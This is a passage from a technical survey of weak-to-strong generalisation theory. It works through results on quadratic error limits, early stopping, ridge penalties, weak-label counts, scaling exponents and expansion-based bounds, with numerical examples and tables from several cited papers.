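and this is never less than ¾L². For small L it is close to L² itself.

The student in the first example got well below this limit, reaching an error of 0.0006 when its teacher's error of 0.25 would put the limit at 0.047. The limit does not apply because that teacher was not ideally trained. Suppose the teacher's only feature always combines the two patterns in the ratio 1 to 0.5. Ideal training would scale its predictions down to 0.8 of the first pattern and 0.4 of the second, for an error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. This teacher underestimates the first pattern in order to reduce its error on the second. Stopping early removes most of the unwanted 0.4, but the student cannot use the weak labels to restore the 0.2 missing from the first pattern. Its error is about 0.041 at t = 7,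 close to 0.2² = 0.04.

A student can improve only a little on a very weak teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.9, slightly better than predicting zero, the student's error is at least 0.61. Medvedev and colleagues contrast this with boosting, which combines many predictors that are barely better than chance into an accurate one, whereas their student cannot become accurate by learning from one such teacher.

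The limit depends on starting from zero. A language model that gives sensible answers before fine-tuning does not start from zero, and its starting point may be nearer to the target than any point in the sphere. The theorem therefore does not rule out larger gains for such a model, but it shows that they would have to come from what the model could already do.

### Bias, variance and when to stop

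The exponent of 1.49 leaves a gap below the limit of 2. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, close it for some targets and work out what happens at every stopping time. They use the same procedure as Medvedev and colleagues, with an infinitely wide student. For a target whose patterns all have the same eigenvalue λ, their formula for the student's error reduces to

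(L + (1 − L)e^(−λt))² + L(1 − L) × q(t).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The variance is taken over teachers with different random neurons, not over training samples, so for any one teacher the error it measures is completely systematic.

The bias term falls from 1 to L² as the student learns the target. The quantity q(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the student learns the patterns that hold the teacher's leftovers. After unlimited training, the error is L² + L(1 − L) = L, the same as the teacher's. When L is 0.01, the bias contributes 0.0001 and the variance contributes 0.0099. A student that stops training after the bias has fallen but before the variance has grown therefore avoids nearly all of the teacher's error.

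For a ReLU network and a target that is a single spherical harmonic, Oliveira and Paquette show that such a time exists and that the student's error is then of order L², provided the teacher is wide enough. For example, if the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d³ neurons, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². The result also holds for other activations, such as tanh and the logistic function, if they contain the target's degree.

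How precisely the stopping time must be chosen depends on the teacher's width. A teacher with d^α neurons can represent patterns up to about degree α, because there are about d^k patterns of degree k. Its remaining error is concentrated near degree α. For a target of degree 2, a teacher with d⁷ neurons has an error of order d^(−5).

| Highest degree learned when training stops | Order of the student's error |
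|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d^(−10) |
| 4 | d^(−10) |
| 6 | d^(−7) |
| 8 | d^(−5) |

Because ReLU networks contain no odd degrees above 1, each step down the table from degree 2 onwards multiplies the training time by d². The student can therefore train for d² times longer than necessary and still achieve the full quadratic improvement. Stopping too early does much more harm, because a student that has not yet learned degree 2 has an error of order 1, however good its teacher is.

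Medvedev and colleagues' bound is less sharp in this setting. It gives an improvement only when the teacher's width exceeds d^(2k) for a target of degree k, whereas Oliveira and Paquette need only a width above d^k. The bound's exponent also never exceeds 5/3. But the bound applies in any fixed dimension and to actual random networks, while Oliveira and Paquette analyse a deterministic equivalent, a formula that should match the random errors as d grows.

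For ReLU networks, that match depends on an assumption called Gaussian universality. The errors should behave as they would if the neurons' non-Gaussian outputs were replaced by Gaussian variables with the same covariances, because each error combines a very large number of nearly independent contributions. Researchers have proved versions of this for several models with one stage of training, but not for this procedure, in which one network labels data for another. Oliveira and Paquette simulated a degree-2 target in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions and found that the results followed the formula closely. The exponent of 1.49 also depends on universality, but the underlying bound on the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's does not.

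An explicit penalty can have equally large effects. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that the student's gain can change the rate at which the test error falls (its scaling law).

### Targets of mixed complexity

Most real tasks presumably combine simple and complex patterns, which students learn at different times. Oliveira and Paquette still prove an improvement that grows as a power of d if the teacher is wide enough to represent every degree in the target. The student has to stop training after it learns the target's highest degree but before it reaches the limit of the teacher's capacity. However, the improvement need not be quadratic, and it may almost disappear if the teacher isn't wide enough.

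Two examples show what can go wrong. Both targets consist mainly of a degree-2 pattern with a small degree-4 part.

In the first case, the teacher has d³ neurons and the degree-4 part makes up a share of order 1/d of the target's squared norm. The teacher learns the degree-2 part well but has too few neurons to learn the degree-4 part, which accounts for nearly all of its error of order 1/d. No stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor, because the weak labels contain almost none of the degree-4 part that the student would need to learn. A small teacher error is therefore not enough for a large gain. The gain also depends on whether the error comes from something the teacher added, which the student can filter out, or from something it failed to learn.

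In the second, the teacher has d⁵ neurons and can represent both degrees, and the degree-4 share is of order d^(−5). The teacher's error is of order d^(−3), so a quadratic improvement would give d^(−6). The student cannot get below d^(−5). If it stops before learning degree 4, it misses the small part of the target, which costs d^(−5). If it continues, it also copies the degree-4 leftovers from the teacher's attempt to fit the main pattern, and these cost d^(−5) as well. Each pattern alone would allow a quadratic improvement, but they require different stopping times. (According to the paper's statement on AI use, language models helped to produce both examples, though these orders of magnitude also follow from the general formula.)

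The best stopping time depends on the target, but the student has only the teacher's imperfect labels to learn it from. When Burns and colleagues stopped training their students at the best time, they used true labels to find it. The theory shows that a good stopping time exists, but not how to identify it.

### A student that corrects its teacher's tuning

The teachers so far had the best possible weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask how much the results depend on this. Their teacher is a ridge regression on a limited number of noisy true labels, and their student is a ridge regression on the teacher's predictions for new inputs. Both use the same features, all with an eigenvalue of 1, so neither model learns any direction faster than another. The numbers of features, true labels and weak labels grow in fixed proportion to one another.

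The best penalty for the teacher is then the noise variance times the ratio of features to true labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student can never beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above this value. If the teacher's penalty is below it, the student can gain. When there are more weak labels than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty on the student produces a gain. When there are fewer, the student also loses part of the correct answer, so it can gain only under further conditions and with a penalty in a limited range.

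One of their simulated settings has 500 features, 2,000 true labels and a noise variance of 1, equal to the squared size of the target. The best penalty for the teacher is 0.25. If weak labels are unlimited, the errors are easy to calculate, leaving out the noise that no model can predict:

- A teacher without a penalty has an error of 0.333. Its weights are too large on average, because they include random errors from the noise.
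- Its student can shrink all the weights by a common factor. The best choice is to shrink them by a quarter, which lowers the error to 0.25.
- A teacher with the best penalty has an error of 0.236.

The student improves on its teacher but does not match the better teacher that the developer could have trained instead. Under Moniri and Hassani's assumptions, no method can do better on average than 0.236 with the same labels and no other information about the target. A student that knows no more about the task than this better teacher therefore cannot improve on it on average.

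The second mechanism gives the student some of that other information. The student's penalty still shrinks most directions but barely shrinks one, which is equivalent to a pretrained first layer that amplifies one combination of the inputs. Let ζ be the correlation between this direction and the target's. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's error falls by ζ² times a non-negative amount, which can be enough to beat even an optimally tuned teacher.

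In the same setting, the teacher with the best penalty recovers about 76% of the target and adds random errors in other directions. If the student's free direction matches the target exactly and its penalty on the other directions is very heavy, the student keeps the 76% and drops the random errors. It misses 0.236 of the target, so its squared error is 0.236², or 0.056, which is again the square of the teacher's error. If the correlation between the free direction and the target is 0.98, the student's lowest error is about 0.09. In Moniri and Hassani's simulations with 2,000 weak labels, students of an optimally tuned teacher also beat it over a range of penalties when this correlation was high, but never when the free direction was unrelated to the target.

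A third mechanism in the same paper, in which the student's features change during training, goes beyond ridge regression.

### Better tuning or greater knowledge?

One objection to these results is that the student gains only because it was better tuned than the teacher. If so, weak-to-strong generalisation would be of little practical interest, since tuning the teacher would be simpler.

The objection holds for Moniri and Hassani's first mechanism, in which the student only corrects a fault in the teacher's training. The student's gain disappears once the teacher has the best penalty. An experiment with a carelessly trained teacher could therefore show a gain unrelated to the student's greater strength. Comparing the student with the best-tuned version of its teacher would help check for this.

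In Medvedev and colleagues' networks, tuning the teacher's weights further cannot reproduce the student's gain, because those weights are already the best that its neurons allow. The student adds a bias towards simple patterns. A narrow network cannot implement this bias cleanly, because its few neurons always produce unwanted complex patterns as well. The bias comes from the student's architecture and exists before the student is trained on any labels. Whether it helps depends on the task, as the two-pattern example showed.

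In Moniri and Hassani's second mechanism, tuning the penalty is hard to distinguish from giving the student knowledge of the target, because a penalty that spares the right direction already contains information about the target. They interpret this information as something the student acquired in pretraining. If large language models work similarly, early stopping helps because pretraining has made the correct answer quick to learn. The theories assume that the student learns the useful directions faster and calculate the consequences. They do not show that pretraining produces this ordering, or that a real small model's mistakes lie in directions that a large model learns slowly.

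The quadratic limit is probably more relevant to human supervisors than the repair of bad tuning, because careful supervisors will already have removed the errors that simple shrinkage can correct. If the theory applies to humans, a student can still filter out much of what they add by mistake, but it cannot learn from their labels what they consistently leave out.

A student can beat its teacher even when the two models are alike and tuned the same way. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student share the same features and class of predictors, and both train to convergence with no penalty. Whether the student beats its teacher then depends entirely on the number of weak labels.

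## How does the amount of data affect the student's advantage?

The number of true labels, n, and the number of weak labels, N, affect the student differently. True labels are usually scarce and expensive, whereas the teacher can produce weak labels for as many inputs as the developer can collect. More true labels improve the teacher and change the errors it passes on. More weak labels don't change the teacher, but may let the student average out some of the teacher's errors.

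The projection identity assumes unlimited weak labels, so it describes the limit of that averaging for an unpenalised linear student. With a finite number of labels, the student also picks up some of the errors that its features cannot express.

### What more weak labels can remove

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model often requires moving its weights in only a few of the many possible directions. The number of directions needed is called the intrinsic dimension, and in earlier measurements on language tasks it tended to be lower for better pretrained models. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a linear theory on this observation. The teacher's features span d_w directions and the student's span d_s. Both models are fitted by least squares, with more examples than directions and almost no regularisation. The true labels contain random noise of variance σ². Both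 sets of features can express the target almost perfectly, so the teacher's error comes mainly from fitting some of the noise.

Let d_o be the overlap between the two sets of directions. If both sets come from a single list of perpendicular directions, d_o is the number they share. In general it is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. For Gaussian features, the noise causes the following variances:

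teacher's variance = σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student's variance = σ² × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits the teacher's error along the shared directions in full, however large N is. Along the teacher's other directions, the error is unrelated to anything in the student's features, so it affects the student like independent noise in the labels. A least-squares fit with d_s weights and N examples absorbs only a fraction d_s/N of such noise. (Dong and colleagues measure this error on the inputs the student trained on. On new inputs the fraction is d_s/(N − d_s − 1), which is nearly the same when N is large.)

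They illustrate the mechanism with recognising a car's brand. A weak model might use many details of the car's design, while a strong model might use only the logo. Noise in the true labels distorts the weights the weak model gives to the design details, and the resulting mistakes are almost unrelated to logos.

Suppose the teacher has 200 directions, the student has 100, and there are 401 true labels. The teacher's variance is then exactly σ². The student's variance, in units of σ², depends on the overlap as follows.

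| Weak labels | Overlap of 10 | Overlap of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.456 |
| Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.450 |

In this example, adding more weak labels after the first 10,000 would barely improve the student. If the strong model trained directly on the 401 true labels instead, its variance would be 100/300, or 0.333. The student does better than this when the overlap is 10, but not when it is 90. If the ceiling model trains on true labels for all 10,401 inputs, the PGR with 10,000 weak labels is about 95% for an overlap of 10 and 55% for an overlap of 90.

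Raising the number of true labels, n, from 401 to 2,201 divides every entry in the table by ten, and the teacher's variance too, so the student's relative advantage stays the same. But neither model expresses the target perfectly, and the resulting approximation error does not disappear as n grows. Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is at most the teacher's bias plus the student's own approximation error. Suppose the teacher's approximation error is 0.04σ² and the student's is zero. With an overlap of 10 and 10,000 weak labels, their lower bound on PGR falls from 86% to 50% as n rises from 401 to 2,201. More true labels reduce every model's error, but a growing share of what remains is approximation error, which the theory does not show the student removing.

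Synthetic experiments with these dimensions closely matched the formulas over 40 runs. When noise dominated and the overlap was 10, the student beat both its teacher and the strong model trained directly on true labels, given enough weak labels and a moderate number of true ones. As the number of true labels, n, kept growing, the directly trained model eventually overtook the student. With an overlap of 90, the student beat only its teacher. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise to about the size of the approximation errors, the student could fail to beat even the teacher.

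They also trained linear probes to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. The student was CLIP, an image model pretrained on captions, and the teachers were ResNet image classifiers. PGR rose with the number of weak labels, with diminishing returns, and fell with the number of true labels. It tended to be higher when the teacher's intrinsic dimension was larger than the student's. Adding artificial noise to the true labels also raised PGR, as a theory of variance reduction would predict. In sentiment classification, fully fine-tuned language models responded to noise in a similar way.

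The real-data experiments are weaker evidence about overlap. CLIP and the ResNets have different numbers of features, so Dong and colleagues applied a random rotation to make the directions comparable. The rotation removes any alignment between the models, so the estimated overlap should be close to d_s × d_w divided by a number of features. For ResNet50 this gives 443 × 522/768 = 301.1, and the reported overlap is 301.06. For ResNet18 it gives 443 × 194/512 = 167.9, against a reported 167.64. These figures reflect the sizes of the models and are probably a poor measure of how much they have in common. The synthetic experiments do test the effect of overlap, because the experimenters set it directly.

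A developer with several possible teachers may want to keep some true labels for choosing between them. In Li and Cai's example with two teachers, the best mixture of their labels puts a weight of 5/8 on one teacher, but which one depends on a part of the target that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal. The number of true labels needed to make such choices depends mainly on the teachers, because with m teachers there are at most m − 1 independent comparisons to estimate, however many features the student has.

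### When the labels are close to random

Dong and colleagues assume that the teacher has enough labels to learn the task reasonably well. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) study a teacher that does little better than guessing. In their classification model, the teacher and student each have more features than training labels and fit every label exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. The student therefore reproduces all of its teacher's mistakes on the training inputs. It may still predict well on new inputs, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

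In the model, a few favoured features have larger eigenvalues than the rest, and the true label is the sign of one of them. The teacher's features are a subset of the student's and include the one that determines the label, but the teacher's representation favours it less strongly than the student's does. Since the student can express everything the teacher can, the projection identity by itself predicts no gain.

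All quantities in the theorem are powers of n, the number of true labels. The following values satisfy its conditions, with approximate sizes given for n = 1,000.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | n^1.7 ≈ 126,000 | n^2.2 ≈ 4,000,000 |
| Number of favoured features | n^0.4 ≈ 16 | n^0.5 ≈ 32 |
| Eigenvalue of a favoured feature, relative to an ordinary one | n^0.3 ≈ 8 | n^0.5 ≈ 32 |

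As n grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The strong model would do no better if it trained on the same n true labels. A student trained on weak labels also ends up guessing if it has fewer than about n^1.6 of them, but its accuracy approaches 100% if it has more. Ignoring constants, this threshold is about 63,000 weak labels for n = 1,000, whereas the strong model would need only about n^1.2, or 4,000, true labels to succeed.

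In the proof, the student's score for a new input is a coefficient times the feature that determines the true label, plus an independent random remainder. If ρ is the ratio of the coefficient to the remainder's typical size, the accuracy is ½ + arctan(ρ)/π. This gives 53% when ρ is 0.1, 75% when ρ is 1 and 97% when ρ is 10. As n grows, ρ shrinks towards zero below the threshold and grows without limit above it.

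Extra weak labels can help the student succeed where the teacher fails only if the student's features give more weight to the right answer than the teacher's do. If the two have the same features with the same eigenvalues, the theorem leaves no range in which the teacher fails and the student succeeds.

Adding weak labels may also help the student at first and hurt it later. The theorem requires the number of weak labels, N, to stay below a certain power of n, and Wu and Sahai believe this limit is essentially tight. They expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once weak labels far outnumber features, which is the situation the projection identity describes. In Dong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, more weak labels never increase the student's variance.

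Experiments rarely show anything like a jump from guessing to perfect accuracy. In Wu and Sahai's simulations with 50 true labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually as weak labels were added. They explain that the jump is sharp only in the limit of very large n, and that it depends on the true label exactly following a single direction of the representation. If the alignment is imperfect, the error should move between two intermediate levels.

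A related transition occurs in networks that learn their own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that overfitting is harmless when there are enough weak labels relative to the dimension and the noise, and harmful when there are too few. The result also depends on the strength of the signal. In regression, Xue and colleagues construct a case in which the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly, yet its error on new inputs is 0.16, compared with the teacher's 0.4.

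### Can the error fall at a faster rate?

If the error is proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of labels, 100 times as many labels reduce the error by a factor of 10. If it is proportional to n^(−0.8), they reduce it by a factor of about 40. A student that halves its teacher's error at every n has the same exponent as its teacher, whereas a student with a more negative exponent improves on its teacher by a larger factor as n grows.

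The first result on this question was negative. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues studied linear regression without a penalty. According to later authors, they found that training on a teacher's labels can give lower error than training on true labels but cannot improve the exponent.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion for a different setting. Their teacher and student are both random feature models trained with a ridge penalty. The two models use the same kind of random feature but can differ in width, penalty and number of labels. Unlike the teachers in Medvedev and colleagues' work, this teacher learns from a finite number of noisy true labels.

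The analysis assumes power-law spectra. With the kernel's patterns ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−α), and the target's squared coefficient on the k-th pattern is k^(−1−2αr). A larger α makes the eigenvalues shrink faster. With α = 2, the tenth is a hundredth of the first. A larger r makes the target more concentrated in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

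The paper calculates errors with deterministic equivalents, which are non-random formulas like those in Oliveira and Paquette's analysis. These formulas replace the random features with an effective penalty on the full list of patterns. In the simplest case, the teacher has m features, unlimited data and ideal training. Oliveira and Paquette then find the effective penalty ν by requiring the sum of λ/(λ + ν) over all eigenvalues λ to equal m. Each term is close to 1 when λ is well above ν and close to 0 when λ is well below it, so the sum roughly counts the patterns the model can learn. With eigenvalues 1/k² and 100 features, ν is about 0.00024, the eigenvalue of the 64th pattern. The model behaves much like a ridge regression that learns most patterns before the 64th well and most later ones badly.

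Wu and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for the student. It contains two effective penalties, one for each model, because the teacher's randomness passes through the student's training. The formula's predictions closely matched the student's error in their simulations, including those on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

### Five teachers for one task

The exponents are easier to follow in a specific case. Take α = 2 and r = 1, set the noise variance to 1 and ignore constant factors. A very wide model with n labels and penalty λ learns roughly the first K = √(n/λ) patterns, up to a maximum of n. (Here the penalty is added to the total squared error, whereas the earlier examples used the average.) The part of the target beyond pattern K has a squared size of order K^(−4), and the noise contributes an error of order K/n. The model's error is therefore of order

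K^(−4) + K/n.

The best choice is K = n^0.2, which makes both parts of the error equal to n^(−0.8). With 100,000 labels, the model should learn about 10 patterns, and its error is of order 0.0001. No method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−0.8) for all targets of this difficulty.

Now suppose that this model is the teacher and has learned K_t patterns. For a very wide student that learns a smaller number, K_s, Wu and colleagues' theorem gives an error of order

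K_s^(−4) + K_s/n + (K_s/N)(K_t/n).

The noise parts of this expression agree with Dong and colleagues' formula for a student whose directions all lie among the teacher's. The student inherits the error K_s/n along the patterns it learns, and averages the error along the teacher's remaining patterns over N weak labels. If the student learns at least as many patterns as its teacher, the theorem gives no improvement.

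The last column of the table gives the best result a student can achieve with enough weak labels.

| Teacher | Teacher's penalty | Patterns the teacher learns | Order of teacher's error | Order of best student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide, well tuned | n^0.6 | n^0.2 | n^(−0.8) | n^(−0.8) |
| Very wide, penalty too small | 1 | n^0.5 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.8) |
| Very wide, almost no penalty | 1/n | n | constant | n^(−0.8) |
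| Very wide, penalty too large | n^0.8 | n^0.1 | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.4) |
| Narrow, n^0.3 features | 1 | n^0.3 | n^(−0.6) | n^(−0.8) |

The well-tuned teacher already has the best exponent, so no student can improve on it.

The teachers with small penalties are variance-dominated, meaning most of their error comes from fitted noise. Wu and colleagues prove that some student can always improve the exponent of such a teacher. A teacher with almost no penalty fits about as many patterns as it has true labels, and its error stays of the same order as the noise however many labels it receives. A student with the same number of weak labels and a penalty of n^0.6 learns only the first n^0.2 patterns and achieves the best possible rate. With 100,000 true and 100,000 weak labels, the teacher's error is of order 1 and the student's is of order 0.0001.

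The student does less well with fewer weak labels. With n^0.7 of them (about 3,200), its best error is of order 0.0016. More than n weak labels do not improve the exponent further, because the inherited error K_s/n depends only on the number of true labels.

In this example, the teacher and student have the same features and can have the same number of labels. They differ only in their penalties, so the developer could have achieved the same rate by giving the teacher the student's penalty. The result is a stronger version of the improvement that Moniri and Hassani found when a student corrects its teacher's tuning.

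The teacher with too large a penalty makes mostly bias error, which comes from patterns it has failed to learn. Its labels contain too little of the later patterns for the student to recover them, so the exponent stays at 0.4. Wu and colleagues find that, for very wide models, the exponent always stays the same when bias dominates.

The narrow teacher is also bias-dominated, but because it has too few random features to separate the patterns cleanly. This adds an error of order 1/(P × K) for a model with P features that learns K patterns. With n = 100,000, the teacher has about 32 features, learns about 32 patterns and has an error of order 0.001. No other penalty would improve the exponent of its error. A student with n^0.6 features, or 1,000, and as many weak labels as there are true ones can be tuned to learn only the first 10 patterns. Its limited width adds an error of order 1/(1,000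 × 10), or 0.0001, and the part of the teacher's error that it copies is smaller still.

This case is closer to what people usually mean by weak-to-strong generalisation, because the student has to be wider than the teacher. It also holds when the true labels contain no noise. The mechanism resembles the one in Medvedev and colleagues' networks, where a wide student leaves out most of what a narrow teacher added by mistake. But this case requires r > ½, so the target must be fairly concentrated on the early patterns.

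### How the positive and negative results fit together

Ildiz and colleagues compare training on a teacher's labels with training on true labels, whereas Wu and colleagues compare the student with its own teacher. This difference explains part of the apparent conflict. In Wu and colleagues' theorem too, the student's best possible exponent is the one an optimally tuned teacher reaches from true labels.

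The student's advantage also depends on what stops it from fitting its labels too closely. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement they find to the penalty and the large number of features, and their theorem shows why a penalty matters. A student with no penalty and more features than labels learns about as many patterns as it has labels, so K_s ≈ N. The term (K_s/N)(K_t/n) is then about K_t/n, the teacher's entire variance, and the exponent does not improve. Weak labels reduce the variance only if they far outnumber the patterns the student learns.

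A penalty can ensure this, and so can giving the student few features. Wu and colleagues find that with unlimited weak labels and a fixed penalty, the penalty stops mattering. In that setting, they find that the student, nominally the stronger model, improves the exponent only if it is narrower than its teacher.

The same paper's discussion of very wide models also lists a range of sample sizes in which a student with a negligible penalty would improve the exponent. This appears to be a slip, because in that range the student learns as many patterns as it has labels, and both the student theorem and the paper's condition for variance-dominated teachers rule out an improvement.

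Wu and Sahai's students succeed even though they have no penalty and more features than labels. Their millions of ordinary features all have the same small eigenvalue, so a student can spread the teacher's mistakes thinly across them, with little effect on new inputs. When the eigenvalues follow a power law, they decay too quickly for this. Whether a student can safely fit many weak labels therefore depends on its representation as well as on the sample size.

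The exponents in the table are exact for the deterministic equivalent, but Wu and colleagues have not fully proved that the student's actual error follows that equivalent. Their bound on the difference between the two is roughly 1/√(smallest sample size or width). With 100,000 labels and very wide models, the bound is about 0.003, far larger than the student's predicted error of 0.0001. The proof covers some cases where errors fall very slowly, including one where the teacher's error never vanishes and the student achieves the best possible rate. For the other cases, they conjecture a sharper bound. Their simulations support the conjecture, with students' errors falling at the predicted rates for a variance-dominated, a bias-dominated and a well-tuned teacher, over 25 runs each.

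## Can the structure of the data explain the correction of errors?

Suppose a rule labels film reviews as positive if the word "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and as negative if it appears less often. The rule gives the wrong label to "The villain is horrible and I loved every minute" and the right one to "The villain is incredible and I loved every minute". A student that treats these two sentences as equivalent gives them the same label, so its output must differ from one of the weak labels. If most reviews of this kind have the right label, the student fits the weak labels best by correcting the wrong one.

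The theories above would explain this correction by the directions of a representation that the student can express or learns quickly. Another group explains it by the similarities between inputs. These theories are about classification, where misfit is the share of inputs on which student and teacher disagree. With two classes, each disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake, so the misfit is the sum of the two, and the gain is the corrections minus the new mistakes.

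### Expansion and robustness

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves two bounds of this kind. The first concerns wrong weak labels that the student corrects, and the second concerns inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled, such as reviews that contain neither word. Both bounds start from a definition of neighbours. Two inputs might be neighbours if one paraphrases the other, or if their representations are close together. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and its neighbours the same answer.

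Expansion measures how closely the teacher's mistakes are linked to its correct labels. The definition splits the labelled inputs that share a true answer into those the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. The data has expansion c if, for any group that makes up a share s of the correctly labelled inputs, the group's neighbours include at least a share c × s of the mislabelled ones. This has to hold only for groups that meet a minimum share q and on which some possible student is both right and robust.

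Suppose the teacher labels 80 of 100 negative reviews correctly, c is 0.5, and the student is robust everywhere. If the student classifies all 80 correctly, at least 10 of the other 20 have a neighbour among them, so the student must classify those 10 correctly too. To copy one more of the teacher's mistakes, it would have to get at least 8 of the 80 wrong. The closest fit to the weak labels therefore has a misfit of 10% and a true error of 10%, half the teacher's. If c were 1, the closest fit would correct all 20 mistakes.

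In general, let α be the teacher's error and ν the share of inputs at which the student is not robust. If the misfit and ν are not too large, then

student's error ≤ misfit + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αν/(1 − 2α).

For the 100 reviews, this bound gives 15%, and a tighter but longer version gives the exact 10%. With no expansion and a robust student, the bound is the misfit plus the teacher's error, and that holds for any student.

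For unlabelled inputs, the relevant expansion is from the unlabelled inputs to the labelled ones. Suppose a robust student is wrong on a share u of the unlabelled inputs with a given true answer. These have neighbours among at least a share cu of the correctly labelled inputs, and the student must be wrong there as well. The unlabelled inputs it gets right have neighbours among at least a share c(1 − u) of the mislabelled inputs, and there it must be right. It disagrees with the teacher in both places, so

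misfit ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u),

which rearranges to

u ≤ (misfit − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

The full theorem adds a term for inputs where the student is not robust, and it never guarantees an error below q. A student that fits the weak labels closely must therefore also be correct on most inputs of a kind absent from its training data.

Earlier theorems based on expansion required the student to give the same answer across the whole neighbourhood of most inputs, which ordinary training does not ensure. Lang and colleagues only require the student to agree with most neighbours. If a student gives a randomly chosen neighbour a different answer 1% of the time on average, then at most 10% of inputs can disagree with more than 10% of their neighbours. But the expansion must then still hold when one ignores up to 10% of the links between neighbours.

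### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with the rule about "incredible" and "horrible" as the teacher. The student was a linear classifier on frozen representations from SentenceBERT, a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the teacher exactly by putting all its weight on the rule's two words. But it would not have been robust, because a paraphrase without those words would change its answer.

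A paraphrasing model generated the neighbours, and GPT-4 generated those that had to contain the correct keyword. The student's figures are the worst from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error on labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Misfit | 12% | 29% |
| Expansion from correct to wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error, labelled reviews | 5% | 37% |
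| Student's error, labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on the student's error, unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error, unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The first bound correctly predicted a correction for negative reviews and none for positive ones. On unlabelled reviews, the student did much better than guessing in both classes. The misfit theorem could not have distinguished the two classes, because it applies to squared error and always predicts a gain when its assumptions hold.

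The evidence is still thin because it comes from one dataset with two classes. Measuring expansion also requires the true labels, to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct answers. No known method efficiently finds the group with the lowest expansion, so Lang and colleagues trained many students and took the lowest value among the groups these produced, which could overestimate expansion. Using only one paraphrase per review lowers the estimate, because it misses some neighbours. The bounds for labelled reviews match the tighter formula with ν set to zero, so they appear to depend on the assumption that the student is robust.

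The theory gives little reason to expect a student to correct mistakes that lie close together. If a teacher mislabels a review and all its paraphrases, expansion is low, and a student can fit the wrong labels and still be robust. A human supervisor with a consistent misconception might make such mistakes.

### Inputs with an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest which inputs might let a student correct its teacher's mistakes. In their model, an input can contain an easy pattern, which both teacher and student can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. For example, a review might contain the word "incredible" (easy), a subtle sign of approval (hard), or both. The teacher labels reviews with the easy pattern fairly reliably, but is highly unreliable on those with only the hard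 one. Reviews with both patterns therefore give the student mostly correct labels from which to learn the hard pattern, and it can then use that pattern to label reviews that lack the easy one. Shin and colleagues call the share of inputs with both patterns the overlap density.

Their theorem applies the expansion argument to these groups. The teacher's correct labels on overlap inputs have to expand to its mistakes on hard-only inputs. Let ε be the teacher's error on hard-only inputs, with ε at most 0.5. A robust student then satisfies

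error on hard-only inputs ≤ misfit on hard-only inputs + ε − 2cε(1 − misfit on correctly labelled overlap inputs).

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40% of hard-only inputs, c is 0.9, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 40% of hard-only inputs and on 5% of the correctly labelled overlap inputs. The bound is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 12%.

This formula depends on how closely overlap inputs are linked to hard-only ones, but it does not include the overlap density. Shin and colleagues argue informally that the number of overlap inputs matters for a separate reason, because the student can learn the hard pattern only from them. If 5% of 10,000 weakly labelled inputs contain both patterns, the student has 500 useful examples of the hard pattern.

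Real inputs do not come marked as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues propose a way to detect overlap without true labels.

1. Treat the inputs on which the teacher has low confidence as hard-only. An algorithm chooses the threshold by looking for an abrupt change in the sorted confidence scores.
2. Compare each remaining input's representation with those of the hard-only inputs. If it closely resembles at least one of them, count it as overlap, and otherwise as easy-only.

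Suppose the first coordinate holds the easy pattern and the second holds the hard one. An easy-only input (3, 0) has an inner product of 0 with a hard-only input (0, 2), whereas an overlap input (3, 2) has an inner product of 4 with it. The method ignores the sign of the product because a hard-only input from the other class might be (0, −2). For Gaussian data, Shin and colleagues prove that the average difference between overlap and easy-only inputs equals the squared size of the hard pattern. Detection becomes less reliable as the noise and the number of dimensions grow.

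They then built training sets with different shares of detected overlap. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught a Llama model with 8 billion, using linear probes on 19 language datasets. In a second set of experiments, on nine datasets, the teacher combined several simple labelling rules and the student was a small neural network. Students generally improved as the share of overlap rose. They could do worse than their teachers at low shares, and some came close to the strong ceiling at high shares. But when a dataset had few overlap inputs, a training set with a high share of them had to be small.

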